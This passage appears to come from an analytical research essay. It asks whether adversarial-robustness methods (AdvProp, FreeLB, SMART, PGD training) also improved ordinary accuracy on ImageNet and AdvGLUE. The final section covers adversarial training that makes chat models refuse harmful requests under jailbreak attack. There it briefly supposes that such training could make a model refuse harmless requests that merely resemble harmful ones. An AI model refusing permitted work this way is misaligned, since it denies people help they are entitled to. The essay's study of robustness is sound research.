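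The AdvProp networks might still resist very small perturbations, since Zhang and colleagues allowed larger ones when they attacked their own networks. This would be easy to test directly because the trained AdvProp networks are public.

AdvProp did improve other kinds of robustness, and a comparison with ordinary networks shows how much of this came from higher accuracy alone:

| Test | B5, ordinary | B7, ordinary | B7, AdvProp |
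|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 83.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | 29.4 | 37.7 | 44.7 |
| ImageNet-C, corruption error | 62.3 | 59.4 | 52.9 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 20.8 | 21.8 | 26.6 |

With ordinary training, moving from B5 to B7 adds 0.8 points on ImageNet and 8.3 on ImageNet-A. AdvProp adds 0.7 and 7.0, which is nearly the same ratio. Its gain on ImageNet-A therefore looks like an ordinary capability gain, as expected from the correlation of 97.9%.

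On the other two tests, AdvProp did much better than the trend. It lowered the corruption error by 6.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the move from B5 to B7, and raised accuracy on stylized images by 4.8 points, compared with 1.0. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, AdvProp improved the balance between capability and this kind of robustness, even though it raised both. The trend may understate the benefit of size, though, because Xie and colleagues ran these two tests on 224-pixel images, which are smaller than the larger networks normally take.

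### FreeLB and SMART on AdvGLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested the language models more directly by applying 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks. Some attacks replace words with synonyms or typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Others rearrange a sentence or add a distraction such as a random web address. The test also included difficult examples that people had written.

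Researchers attacked BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and kept only the automatically generated examples that fooled all three. Human annotators then checked that the correct answer hadn't changed. These filters removed around 90% of the examples, which shows how often an attack on text changes the correct answer instead of fooling the model.

The table gives average scores for the large versions of each model. The last column leaves out RTE, the small task on which FreeLB and SMART had some of their biggest gains:

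| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE without RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 31.98 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | 28.32 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 51.41 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | 49.54 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 47.55 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that both methods were particularly helpful for RoBERTa's robustness. This overstates the benefit of FreeLB, which gained 0.26 points, and is doubtful for SMART. SMART's whole average gain depends on RTE, where accuracy rose from 45.39% to 70.39%, or 76 more correct answers out of 304. On the other four tasks taken together, both methods made RoBERTa less robust. On one of the two MNLI test sets, FreeLB lowered accuracy from 50.78% to 31.59%, slightly worse than guessing at random among three answers.

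Even the gain on RTE may not reflect resistance to attack. Wang and colleagues chose most of the examples because those examples fooled ordinary RoBERTa, so a model could score higher just by making different mistakes. DeBERTa reached 78.95% on the same examples without adversarial fine-tuning.

Results for separate kinds of attack don't show a consistent benefit either. SMART raised RoBERTa's average on all five kinds of word-level change, while FreeLB lowered it on four of the five. Both methods train on perturbed embeddings, so such training doesn't reliably protect models against changed words.

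FreeLB did better on the human-written examples. Its score on a set of questions about negation and the order of events rose from 37.78 to 66.87, and on another set it answered 37 of 57 questions correctly, compared with 20 for ordinary RoBERTa. These results would fit the idea that FreeLB improves understanding of difficult sentences without protecting against attacks. But the scores are reported without any measure of variation between random seeds, so the differences are only suggestive.

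AdvGLUE also probably overstates how robust these models are, because it is a fixed set of examples. A determined attacker would search for changes that fool the particular model in use.

### Three readings of the cases

Hendrycks and Mazeika drew no conclusions from the language-model results beyond a brief remark about a one-off improvement. Neither they nor Ren and colleagues have defended the interpretations below, which are inferences from the experiments.

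These cases could refute the claim. Researchers developed PGD training to defend models, and within about two years the PGD attack had helped set an ImageNet record. Rebuffi and colleagues' vision transformer is better evidence. It beat an ordinarily trained network on clean images when using one token and resisted attacks when using the other. The two modes shared nearly all their parameters, so learning to resist attacks evidently helped with ordinary images.

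But that network is never at its most accurate and its most robust at the same time, which matters because attackers don't announce themselves.

The same experiments could instead support the claim, because most of the gains came only after researchers had relaxed the worst-case aim. Training on PGD images alone lowered clean accuracy. ResNets gained accuracy only with separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images, and AdvProp discarded the adversarial layers after training. A single perturbation shared by the whole dataset improved clean accuracy as much as attacks tailored to each image, even though it was far from the worst case for most images. On this view, regularization improved ordinary accuracy, while training for robustness still reduced it.

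The exceptions come from easy data. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training on MNIST reduced errors on both clean digits and one-step adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues' larger MNIST network also improved slightly on clean digits while becoming much more robust. Clean accuracy and robustness therefore don't always conflict, although none of these experiments avoided the conflict on ImageNet with a single set of parameters and a strong attack.

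VAT and TRADES suggest that adversarial training has no typical effect on capability, contrary to the assumption behind both readings. They use nearly the same penalty, but VAT raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TRADES lowered it by about ten points. Adversarial weight perturbation began as a defence, and Kaggle teams used it to gain fractions of a point on ordinary test data. The effect on capability may depend on the settings and on who is using the technique, regardless of what its inventors intended.

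Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing whether a safety method can be used to increase general capabilities, but the test can miss such a use if it covers only the method's published settings. At the settings Mądry and colleagues published, PGD training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost eight points. Anyone who measured only that would have concluded that the method had no use for capabilities. Finding AdvProp required smaller perturbations, clean images in every batch, and a change to the normalization layers that nobody had yet proposed.

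This reading could be used to excuse almost any result. Many techniques will help somewhere with enough tuning, so the size of the gains matters, as does whether they could have been achieved without the security research.

### How much the security research contributed

Goodfellow and colleagues' early work and VAT were meant to improve generalization from the start, so they don't count as defences turned to another purpose. The clear cases are AdvProp and adversarial weight perturbation. FreeLB is a mixed case because its inventors wanted better accuracy but built on PGD training and "free" adversarial training, which other researchers had designed as defences.

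The gains from adversarial training were small compared with those from mainstream research on average performance. In Wang and colleagues' GLUE results, replacing BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same basic design but better pretraining, added 5.7 points. SMART then added 1.2 and FreeLB 0.8. On images, AdvProp added 0.7 points to B7, while a method that used 300 million extra unlabelled images added 2.4. This comparison somewhat favours average-case research, because RoBERTa was one of its successes and most attempts at better pretraining presumably achieved less. A fairer comparison would include the failures on both sides and the computation each project used.

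Better pretraining also improved robustness more than SMART did, at least as measured by AdvGLUE. Moving from BERT to RoBERTa raised the score by 16.5 points, nearly five times as much as adding SMART to RoBERTa. But capability research doesn't reliably improve robustness. ELECTRA, another pretrained model, had the highest GLUE score of the models Wang and colleagues tested (93.16) but scored only 41.69 on AdvGLUE.

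It is harder to say what would have happened without the security research. Penalties on input sensitivity date from 1992, and the theory of training with noise from 1995, so the basic idea didn't depend on concern about attackers. Other methods also came close to the same gains. RandAugment nearly matched AdvProp without an attack, R3F roughly matched SMART with random noise, and sharpness-aware minimization came from separate work on flat minima. The gains from the pyramid attack on vision transformers are the hardest to get another way, because a version with random perturbations added almost nothing. That method would probably have arrived later without a decade of work on attacks.

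Worst-case research did improve ordinary performance, but by much less than the leading average-case methods, and often by no more than a simpler substitute. The claim is therefore accurate about the size of the gains, but it isn't a guarantee, because a loss of accuracy at the settings a defender prefers is weak evidence of what someone else could do with the same attack.

### Adversarial training for chat models

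Researchers now also use adversarial training to make chat models refuse harmful requests under attack. One version, *latent adversarial training*, perturbs the numbers passed between a model's layers instead of its input. (Szegedy and colleagues had also perturbed inner layers in their 2013 experiments.)

The mechanism behind FreeLB's gains may not carry over to safety training. FreeLB perturbs examples of the task the model will be tested on, so any smoothing directly affects that task. Safety training typically perturbs harmful requests and rewards refusals, while separate, unperturbed data maintains the model's ordinary skills. A large gain in mathematics or coding would therefore be surprising, and a loss is easier to imagine, for example if the model starts refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

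Ren and colleagues say that some methods have already made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable. Their jailbreak results fit with this, since resistance to jailbreaks wasn't a by-product of capability in the chat models they tested. But those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations with capability could be different now.

A direct experiment would continue training two copies of one chat model on the same data for the same number of updates, one with perturbations and one without. Comparing the copies on knowledge, coding and harmless requests would separate the effect of the perturbations from the effect of extra training. A third copy should have its perturbation budget tuned for general performance instead of refusals, because this kind of change turned PGD training into AdvProp.
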